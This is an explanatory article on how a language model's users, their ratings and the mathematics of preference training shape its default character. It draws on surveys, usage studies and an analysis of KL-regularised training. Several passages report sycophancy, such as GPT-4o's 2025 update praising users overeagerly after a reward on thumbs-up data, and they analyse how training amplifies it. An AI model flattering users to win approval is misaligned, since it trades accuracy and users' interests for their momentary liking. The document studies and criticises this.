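# How a Language Model's User Base Shapes Its Trained Character

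## How users' signals can reach a model's character

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests in a recognisable manner. Some of that further training draws on what users do, such as which answers they rate, which of two answers they pick and which conversations they continue. These users are not a random sample of humanity. The resulting model may also influence who keeps using it, how much they use it and what they come to want, and those people then supply the signals for the next version. Whether this forms a feedback loop depends on many steps between a user's click and a change in the model's manner.

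### Character, and how training sets it

Trained character is the tone, values and habits a model shows by default, set by training rather than by a user's instructions. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave versions of one small open model different characters and asked each where to buy steroids. All of them declined to help. The sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one used the image of rivers carving stone. The differences were mostly in manner, but changing a model's manner also changes the values it appears to hold. A persona written around human flourishing was more concerned with ethics than one written around love, and less prone to sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

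A language model has hardly any character after its first stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a Llama model from Meta with only this first training named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, faith-based charities and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that had received further training, which developers call post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

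The classic method begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make each word of those answers more probable. This teaches the question-and-answer format and supplies a first, rough persona. Developers then gather preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses a person chose. They use these records to train a reward model, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model. The reward model takes in text and outputs a single number that predicts human approval. Training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one, and the formula used to do this matters a good deal when users disagree. The reward model turns particular people's choices among a limited number of answers into a general rule that can score any answer, on any subject, for any user.

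In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human approval, and some text scores well but reads badly, so training goes too far without a limit. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one saved after supervised fine-tuning. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of this step, calls the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. The penalty also limits how far one round of training can change the model's character. If developers use each new model as the reference for the next, the reference shifts too, so the penalty limits change less over many versions.

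Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers a computer can check, in mathematics or programming for instance, without relying on anyone's taste. Lambert describes learning from human feedback as now just one part of post-training. But that part largely concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is the natural place to look for an influence on character.

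### How much weight users have

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for ChatGPT as combining many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour, but OpenAI gave no figures for them. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic had added an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User approval can therefore matter a lot without being the largest signal, because its effect depends on how strongly the other signals counteract it.

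Other developers describe a different balance. In the 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic wrote that post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and that paid crowd workers help with preference selection. Maiya and colleagues used no human ratings. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona (one includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously") and had a larger model answer prompts in keeping with them. They trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own, then trained it on texts in which it described itself and talked to itself. The method worked on three open models. A developer can therefore set a model's character from a page of prose, and developers differ in how much influence they choose to give users.

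Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, though some data comes from consumer use. This weakens the case for a feedback loop, because contractors do not stop using the product when its tone changes. But paid raters are also an unusual group, so the sample is still not representative. Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow their instructions or their own values.

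### Routes from users into training

Direct ratings are the most obvious signal, but few users give them. Developers can instead turn to other usage signals, treating actions such as regenerating an answer or continuing a chat as signs of approval or disapproval. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, eye movements while 59 paid online workers read answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model given these recordings predicted preferences with 64% accuracy, against 55% for one given only the text. The lower figure shows how poorly a reward model may predict an individual's taste from text alone. But these workers had agreed to webcam recording for pay, and a developer who collected such data from the public would get it only from users who agreed.

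The conversation itself is a richer source of signals. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should learn from it directly. They object that hired annotators judge isolated questions in an unnatural setting, whereas users have real goals and react to the model's replies. Annotation data therefore reflect the annotators' own opinions, and grow only as fast as the labelling budget. The researchers had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.51% of the messages as renewed attempts at a request with some feedback attached, such as a correction or clarification, and 1.25% as praise, a ratio of about twenty to one. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83.15% of user messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

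They tried two ways of using this material. In one, the model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up ("Could you provide more details?"), and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, a language model first condenses each user's history into a short persona. The chat model produces 64 candidate answers to a request, a reward model scores them based on the persona, and training favours the best over the worst. Ten human judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. Because each example includes a persona, the trained model is meant to adapt to each user. If a developer left out the personas and pooled everyone's feedback, training would fit one character to all users.

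Data filtering also affects whose conversations shape the model. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Their rewriting method gained 23.4 points on their user-based test with quality filtering and only 2.5 points without it. The noise they wanted to remove included low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, and signals "misaligned with common expectations". Filtering out that last category will probably exclude some sincere users with unusual tastes. Their own results suggest this would be a loss, since training on 1,268 users beat training on an equal amount of data from ten.

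Researchers still disagree about how much a model can learn from conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short, human-designed test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that guards against one kind of noise, because the training signal falls close to zero when a user's next message is unrelated to the previous answer. Jin and colleagues worked with a fixed set of old conversations. They expect major gains from a deployed model that continually learns from its own users, the arrangement in which a loop could form, but they did not build one.

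Users can also influence a model's character through what they ask. Lambert points out that the prompts in post-training determine the range of topics the model trains on. If developers draw those prompts from real traffic, the heaviest users determine which situations the model trains on, even if developers don't use anyone's opinion of the answers. A model trained mostly on programming questions may have a well-developed manner for programmers but respond to someone writing about a bereavement with whatever habits carry over.

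A/B tests come later, before a launch, when OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The test doesn't change the model. The developer either ships the candidate or doesn't, so each test provides little information. But that decision applies to the model's entire character, including traits that no metric covers. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the test users liked it, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response.

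Public complaint is the least systematic route but at times a powerful one. OpenAI withdrew that same update after a week in which, Fortune (2025) reported, users flooded social media with examples of the model's overeager praise. A later campaign pushed the other way. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after hearing from what OpenAI (2026) called "a subset of Plus and Pro users", paying subscribers who liked its warmth and conversational style. The company said this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which everyone else used too. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though more may have shared the taste, since the newer models had by then adopted some of its warmth. When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, the users who objected were easy to notice. Fortune (2026) described a small group of advocates begging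 for the model's life, and a podcast host interviewing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned thousands of messages about it arriving in the chat.

### The argument for a loop

The suspicion that a user base and a character feed each other comes down to four premises.

1. The people who send signals differ from the target population in what they prefer about character.
2. Those signals carry real weight in training.
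3. Training moves the model's default behaviour towards what the heavily counted groups prefer.
4. The new behaviour changes who stays, how much they use the model or what they want, in a way that strengthens the original skew.

The target population in the first premise is the set of people whose preferences the model is supposed to reflect. A skew can't be measured until someone names that population, and the choice affects the result. "We build these models for our users," OpenAI wrote in its account of the sycophancy episode. If the target is whoever uses the model at the moment, a model that drives away half its users can end up matching its target perfectly, whereas if the target is all adults in a country, the same model now matches that target less well. The makeup of the user base also depends on whether one counts people or the signals they send, because a group that is a tenth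 of the people may send half of the signals.

Premises 1 to 3 alone produce a one-off bias. Suppose the same users send the same signals in every training round, meaning each cycle of deploying a model, collecting signals and training the next version. The model's character may take several rounds to reach what those users prefer, and should then roughly stop changing. This bias can be serious, but a developer can correct it with a single reweighting of the data. Only the fourth premise creates a loop, in which the user base itself changes and so changes the character that training moves toward.

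A model's behaviour can change its users' signals in two ways. Suppose a model becomes chattier. People who like short answers may leave or use it less, so the next round of signals comes from users who are fonder of chat. This is a composition shift, a change in who uses the model or how much, caused by the model's own behaviour. Or the same people may stay and get used to the chat until short answers feel cold. This is a preference shift, a change in what the same users want, also caused by the model. Approval of chatty answers rises either way, so the two can look identical in the data, and a developer needs records that follow individual users over time to tell them apart.

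The last clause of premise 4 may well be false in particular cases. Users who prefer short answers might stay and press thumbs-down more often than anyone else, which would increase their share of the signals and reduce the skew. Complaints had a similar effect in April 2025, when users reacted loudly against a push towards flattery and OpenAI reversed course within days. Developers' responses also matter. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible response to flattery that pleases users only briefly, but it also favours people who stay long enough to have a long-term opinion.

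### Drift, narrowing and misrepresentation

If the suspicion is right, three different things may go wrong, and each can happen without the other two.

Drift is a change in a model's trained character over rounds of training that the developer did not intend. For example, OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably helped by the reuse of model outputs as training examples. Users' complaints about an overfamiliar tone prompted the first investigation, but the change came from a reward OpenAI had designed, not from a skew in the user base. No group's preferences had displaced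 another's, and the habit hardly reduced the range of things the models could say.

Narrowing is a loss of variety in what a model says, or in what its users say. It can be deliberate. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly their models favoured each of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive". Character training made these preferences far more pronounced, so each model's manner became more predictable. Three models that had ranked the traits rather differently (an average rank correlation of 0.44) now ranked them much alike (0.87). These changes were the purpose of the training, so they weren't drift. If a model's intended users happen to like the chosen persona, it doesn't misrepresent them either.

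Misrepresentation is a gap between the preferences a model's character reflects and those of the target population. It can exist even if the character never changes and the model's responses are varied. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional responses and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. A language model inferred these preferences from what the users typed, so some may reflect the kind of work they brought to ChatGPT more than the style they like. A developer might train a model on these users, intend it to serve all adults, and release a formal assistant that never changes afterwards. If adults overall are evenly split between the two styles, the model has misrepresented them since its release, however varied its formal prose is, and comparing versions will not reveal the gap.

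## Who the users are and whose signals are counted

Half of American adults never use a chatbot, so their preferences don't reach developers through ratings or continued chats. Among those who do use one, some seldom open the app, some use a plan whose conversations the developer doesn't train on, and many never rate an answer. Filters then discard part of what remains. Premise 1 of the argument for a loop is that the people who send signals have different preferences from the target population. Whether this is true depends on how unevenly each step removes signals from different groups, and on whether the people whose signals are lost want a different character from those whose signals are counted.

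### From adults to daily users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. In February 2026, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in summer 2024. Only 24% used one daily, 16% several times a day or more, and 4% "almost constantly".

Chatbot users were younger and better off than the population. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use was also higher among people with high family incomes (66%) than among those with low ones (41%). Asian adults had the highest rate of any ethnic group, at 70%, though Pew's estimate covers only those who speak English. The rates for White, Hispanic and Black adults were all between 46% and 49%. Republicans and Democrats used chatbots at nearly the same rate, 49% and 50%.

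The age and gender gaps are both wider for daily use than for any use. Adults under 30 were about three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot at all, and more than four times as likely to use one daily (31% against 7%). *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, October 2026), which draws on the same February survey, reports that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates (50% and 47%) but that men use them more often, with 27% of men and 20% of women using one daily. A developer who counted conversations instead of people might therefore see a sizeable gender gap rather than hardly any.

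These totals cover all chatbots together, but each developer collects signals from its own users. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group that ever uses each product:

| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Grok | Claude | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 30 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 30–49 | 55 | 34 | 22 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
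| 50–64 | 37 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 65 and over | 19 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All adults | 44 | 24 | 17 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Pew asked only half the sample about each product other than ChatGPT, so the smallest figures are rough, but the products clearly have different users. Adults under 30 were about three times as likely as those over 65 to use ChatGPT, less than twice as likely to use Copilot, and perhaps ten times as likely to use Claude. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), the June chapter that Park's article reprints, found that equal shares of men and women (44%) used ChatGPT, while 9% of men and 4% of women used Claude, and 11% of men and 4% of women used Grok. Two developers who trained in the same way on their own users' signals would therefore be fitting their models to different groups of people.

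User bases also change quickly, though estimates of how quickly vary. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% three months later. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) reports that daily use for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. Question wording accounts for some of the differences between polls. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% of adults in March 2026 said they had used an "AI service" in the past week, the same share that had told Pew a few weeks earlier that they ever used a chatbot.

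The user base of a small product can change even faster. Epoch AI, a research group that ran the March poll with Ipsos, found that Claude's weekly reach rose from 3.0% to 4.3% of US adults over three surveys in March and April 2026. If that estimate is right, the increase since March made up roughly three in ten of Claude's weekly users in April. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly series, begun in October, that records how many of the past seven days people used AI and separates personal use from paid work. A developer's critics need figures like these because a measure of whether people ever use AI counts someone who tried a chatbot for a birthday poem the same as someone who has it open all day.

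### ChatGPT's users worldwide

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's own records, whereas surveys rely on people's memory of what they did. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper follows ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and the economist David Deming joined them from Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains that software sorted 1.5 million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. The study covers only consumer plans and excludes minors.

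Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages that came from users who had stated their age, according to Quartz. Harvard Gazette (2025) applies that share to all 2.6 billion daily messages, but the true share is lower if older people are less inclined to state their age. Since this is a share of messages, it doesn't mean that nearly half of the users are that young.

The finding seems to conflict with Pew's, which showed that Americans in their thirties and forties were at least as likely as those under 30 to use a chatbot daily (34% against 31%). Several differences between the studies could explain this. Pew surveyed only Americans, asked about all chatbots, and measured daily use rather than the number of messages. Its respondents could also include their use of an employer's account, which the ChatGPT study leaves out. That exclusion probably removes more messages from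 people in mid-career than from students.

The gender mix of a user base can change substantially in under three years. About 80% of ChatGPT's early users had typically masculine first names, Quartz reports. Typically feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names by January 2024 and 52% by July 2025. They were still over half in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The method omits names that are ambiguous or missing from its reference lists. This probably affects some languages more than others, but it is unlikely to account for such a large change.

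The shift away from a mostly male user base counts against the strongest version of the loop. If the early users had shaped a character that put women off, the male majority should have lasted, but it didn't. We can't tell from the records whether more women would have come sooner to a model with a different manner. But the technology's spread to the general public seems to have outweighed any influence the first users had.

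By May 2025, ChatGPT use was also growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, OpenAI reports. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports particularly strong growth in countries with a GDP per head between $10,000 and $40,000. A country with fast growth may still supply few of the users, since a tripling could mean that use rose from 1% of adults to 3%. Worldwide averages also hide local differences. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that Indian usage skews noticeably younger than the global average and that a gender gap remains, though it has begun to narrow.

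Preference data go out of date when the user base changes this quickly. In January 2024, 37% of users' classifiable names were feminine, and by July 2025, 52% were. A reward model trained on choices from the first date and still in use at the second would have learned from a different mix of users than the one it served. Requests changed too, with messages unrelated to work growing from 53% to more than 70% of the total over the period of the study.

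### Whose conversations OpenAI may train on

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on what users submit, including prompts, files, images, audio and video, unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that, unless business customers opt in, the company doesn't train on their inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, which firms use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. One way API customers can opt in is by leaving feedback on an answer in OpenAI's Playground.

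The business rule shifts the pool towards personal conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found work use more common among educated people in highly paid professions, who are also likely to have an employer's account. If a lawyer drafts contracts on the firm's Enterprise plan and asks about recipes at home, only the recipe conversations enter the pool. If professionals prefer a dry, formal assistant at work, the rule removes many of the conversations in which they would show that preference. It also limits how far heavy professional users can dominate the data, although they may be the developer's best customers.

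Much less is known about consumers who opt out. OpenAI publishes regular usage figures under the name Signals. According to its method notes, the sample excludes deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who give their age as under 18, and users who have opted out of training. The figures therefore describe something close to the pool OpenAI may train on, and they can't show how the people outside it differ.

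Users who opt out of training are plausibly warier about privacy. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 54% of non-users said worry about their information was a major reason for not using it. If the same worry leads some users to opt out, the training data underrepresent people who would prefer an assistant that asks fewer personal questions.

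### Who leaves feedback, and what it contains

Little public data exists on how often users press the thumbs buttons, though this may be the most selective step. If users rated one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages, they would produce 2.6 million ratings a day, but more ratings from the same sort of people don't make the sample more representative.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) observes that people who click are mostly very pleased or very displeased. In its simulations, a plain average of the ratings missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Because the feedback was artificial, the result indicates how much such a bias could distort the average but doesn't measure the bias at any real company. In Pew's survey, 11% of users said they enjoyed using chatbots "a great deal" and 5% "not at all", while the largest group, 38%,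 chose "some". If only people at those two extremes rated answers, about a sixth of users would supply all the ratings.

Feedback given in conversation takes no extra click, so it may come from a wider group of users. But researchers know about it largely from unusual volunteers. According to Liu and colleagues, WildChat, a widely used collection, gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. Another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from Chatbot Arena, a site people visit to compare models, and it contains more edge cases and badly defined tasks. These collections probably underrepresent people who are too private to trade their logs for access and ordinary users who have no interest in testing chatbots.

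The content of such feedback matters for premise 1 because some corrections would improve an answer for everybody, while others express one person's taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They used one language model to pick out critical feedback from real English conversations and a second to judge whether each piece should apply to all future users who asked the same question. The second model judged that 47.9% should. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

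Roughly half of the feedback was personal. Pooling all of it would combine people's tastes into one default, so if vegans corrected recipes more often than other people, the default recipe would drift towards vegan food. Removing the personal half protects against that, but it relies on a language model to identify the universal wishes, and that model's own trained character could affect which ones it picks.

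Automatic filters may also fail by overlooking useful corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to revise flawed answers, with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision with feedback had worked, the researchers asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. They argue that Liu and colleagues found user feedback so noisy because the judge model overlooked the corrections and rewarded general changes of style. The argument is plausible but not settled, because on real conversations human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed. If they are right, developers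 who use a language model to filter feedback will discard some information that users have and the model lacks.

### People, messages and ratings

Even a neutral choice of what to count can change the results. OpenAI samples messages at random for its Signals data, whereas the 2025 study sampled conversations first and then one message from each. OpenAI notes that some reported shares differ as a result. Sampling by message gives more weight to people who hold long conversations.

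A group's share of users can differ widely from its share of messages or ratings, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. In a week, 200 office workers send 60 messages each, 300 students send 40 each, and 500 occasional users send 4 each. Three quarters of the office workers' messages go through business plans that the developer doesn't train on, and a tenth of everyone else's come from people who have opted out of training. Of the remaining messages, office workers rate one in 200, students one in 100, and occasional users one in 50.

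| Share of | Office workers | Students | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Messages | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Messages open to training | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| Ratings | 9% | 68% | 23% |

Office workers make up a fifth of the people, send nearly half of the messages, and give less than a tenth of the ratings. Occasional users are half of the people but send few messages, and their share of the ratings is higher than their share of the messages only because they rate more readily. Filtering could reverse that increase. Over ten weeks, a student leaves between three and four ratings on average, and an occasional user leaves fewer than one. A rule that kept only people with at least two ratings, similar to the minimum history that Jin and colleagues required, would remove most of the occasional users.

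### Do these groups want different characters?

One could object that none of this matters if students, office workers and everyone else like the same kind of assistant. The objection is correct as far as it goes, and some algebra makes it exact. Let a group make up a share *p* of the target population and a share *q* of the signals. Let *a* be the fraction of the group that likes some trait, such as a casual tone, and *b* the fraction of everyone else that likes it. Approval in the target population is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and approval in the signals is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

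(*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

The error is the size of the skew multiplied by the size of the disagreement, so if either is zero there is no error. Suppose 70% of the students in the example like a casual tone and 40% of the other users do. Then 49% of all users like it, but because students leave 68% of the ratings, about 60% of the ratings favor it. The developer would see a clear majority for a tone that slightly less than half of users like. If 45% of the other users liked it, the gap would shrink from about 11 points to under 10.

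In the largest relevant study, users disagreed about which models were better, mostly by age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two anonymous models at once, on a topic they chose, and then pick the better one. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each age, political and ethnic group. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

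These rankings reflect both a model's manner and how well it did the task, so they don't isolate character. Many of the lower-ranked models were so close together that a small change in taste could move one several places. Magistral Medium did particularly well on how smoothly it conversed, which suggests that younger people were responding at least partly to its manner. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

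Participants disagreed much less about values, or at least expressed fewer preferences about them. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations may rarely reveal differences in values between two models. If so, a developer learns far more about tone than about ethics from usage signals in such conversations, whichever users send them.

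Two other studies support the objection. *HumT DumT* (2025) examined who prefers answers that sound human, using PRISM, a collection of ratings that records each rater's race, gender, age and familiarity with language models. None of these made a statistically significant difference. People generally preferred the less human-sounding answer, except in greetings. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared original answers with versions revised to reduce risks such as unfairness, and people preferred the revised version 66.8% of the time. Native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer it, but the study found no significant effect of language, location or experience overall, so that gap may be noise. A group can evidently favour a different model without differing on every trait researchers choose to measure.

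How people come to give their opinion may matter more than their demographic group. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that raters reward in several collections of preference data. Raters treated most traits similarly across the collections. But votes from a public arena, where anyone can compare models, did not favour polite answers as the other collections did, and they barely favoured answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations. Some of this may come from what arena visitors ask, since people testing a model's limits care little about politeness. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on arena votes would get a blunter model than one who relied on the other collections.

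Age groups would bring different requests even if they all liked the same tone. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those over 65. A model trained on real traffic will therefore learn to comfort people mostly from young people's problems.

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that users approve of it. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, yet 48% of them expect AI to harm society, the highest share of any age group. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Changing the data settings or the rating buttons won't capture their preferences, so a developer whose target population is all adults has to ask nonusers directly.

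## How training combines users who disagree

The people whose signals a developer collects will disagree about what they like, however careful the collection, and the developer usually wants one model. Premise 3 of the argument for a loop is that training moves the model's default behaviour towards what the heavily counted groups prefer. The mathematics of the standard method supports this when there are only two styles to choose between, and a small majority in the data can then produce a model that nearly always behaves as the majority likes. With three or more styles, training can favour a style other than the majority's favourite. If the model can tell from a conversation which group a user belongs to, it can also learn a separate style for even a tiny group.

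### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about how people choose, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a score *r*, and the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the gap is zero, each answer wins half the time. If A leads by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, it wins 88%.

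Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose an assistant has just two styles, warm and terse, and a fraction *p* of the choices favour the warm one. The best-fitting scores predict exactly this fraction, which makes the gap between them (warm minus terse) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 60% of the choices favour warmth, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A gap of 0.41 could describe a population in which everyone slightly prefers warmth and picks it six times in ten, or one in which 60% of people always want warmth and 40% always reject it. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases because its input doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward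 model doesn't receive as input. When a developer pools signals from many users, each user's identity is hidden context.

### From scores to a default style

When the chat model trains on these scores, the penalty that keeps it close to the reference model is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It takes the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages this over the answers the new model gives. KL is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

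average reward − β × KL,

where β is a number the developer chooses. A large β keeps the new model close to the reference, and a small one lets the rewards dominate. The best possible model gives each answer *y* the probability

(reference probability of *y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that the distribution in the formula, here called the target, maximises the training objective. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as β ln(target probability/reference probability) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the target. The first term is fixed, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum,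 zero, when the new model equals the target.

For the warm and terse styles, the result is easiest to read as odds. The odds of a warm answer after training are the odds in the reference model multiplied by (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β). If the two styles start out equally likely, the trained model is warm this often:

| Signals favouring warmth | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
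| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the signals. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, so 60% support produces a model that is warm 98% of the time. If support falls to 45%, the model is warm only 12% of the time. This 15-point drop reverses the model's default, and a user who didn't know the data had changed would think the developer had replaced the assistant.

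The algebra for skewed signals implies that overall approval of a trait shifts by the change in a group's share of the signals multiplied by the gap between that group's approval and everyone else's. If 70% of students and 40% of other users like warmth, the students' share would have to fall from two thirds to one sixth to bring approval down from 60% to 45%. A much smaller change can bring approval below half when it starts near an even split. Women's estimated share of ChatGPT's users rose by 15 points in eighteen months. If their share of the signals rose by the same amount, and men's approval of some trait were 30 points higher than women's, overall approval would fall by 4.5 points, say from 52% to 47.5%. A model trained at β = 0.1 would then show the trait 27% of the time instead of 69%.

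Premise 3 therefore holds in the two-style case, but how much the model changes depends heavily on how divided its users are. A developer who retrains on slightly different users may get a noticeably different assistant if opinion is close to evenly split. When opinion is lopsided, the user base can change a lot without any visible effect on the model, since most people wouldn't notice the difference between 98% and 99%.

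The numbers in the table describe the best possible model, and real training stops before reaching it. β also means little on its own, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to limited data often gets the scores wrong, and that β can then help by rescaling them. So a developer who reports β = 0.1 hasn't necessarily raised users' odds to the tenth power. To measure the exaggeration in a given system, one would have to compare the split in its training signals with the split in its answers.

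Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model but starts from the same formula, so it doesn't avoid the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, also proves that training against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Such training may not be the only cause of sycophancy, though. Some researchers have found it in models without such training, but a later check on OpenAI's base models did not find it.

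### How minority tastes disappear

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. Dropping the penalty is the simplest way to cause it. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, that answer has a slightly higher score, and a model trained only to maximise the score will give it every time. A very small β has nearly the same effect.

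Xiao and colleagues' main concern, however, is the reference model. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the split in the signals only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. Suppose the reference model is warm 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and 60% of the signals favour warmth, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies the two, giving odds of 1 to 6, so the trained model is warm only 14% of the time. If the reference model is never warm, no amount of approval will make the trained model warm, because the formula multiplies the reward term by zero. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even when the reward model describes people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with other common measures of distance doesn't remove it.

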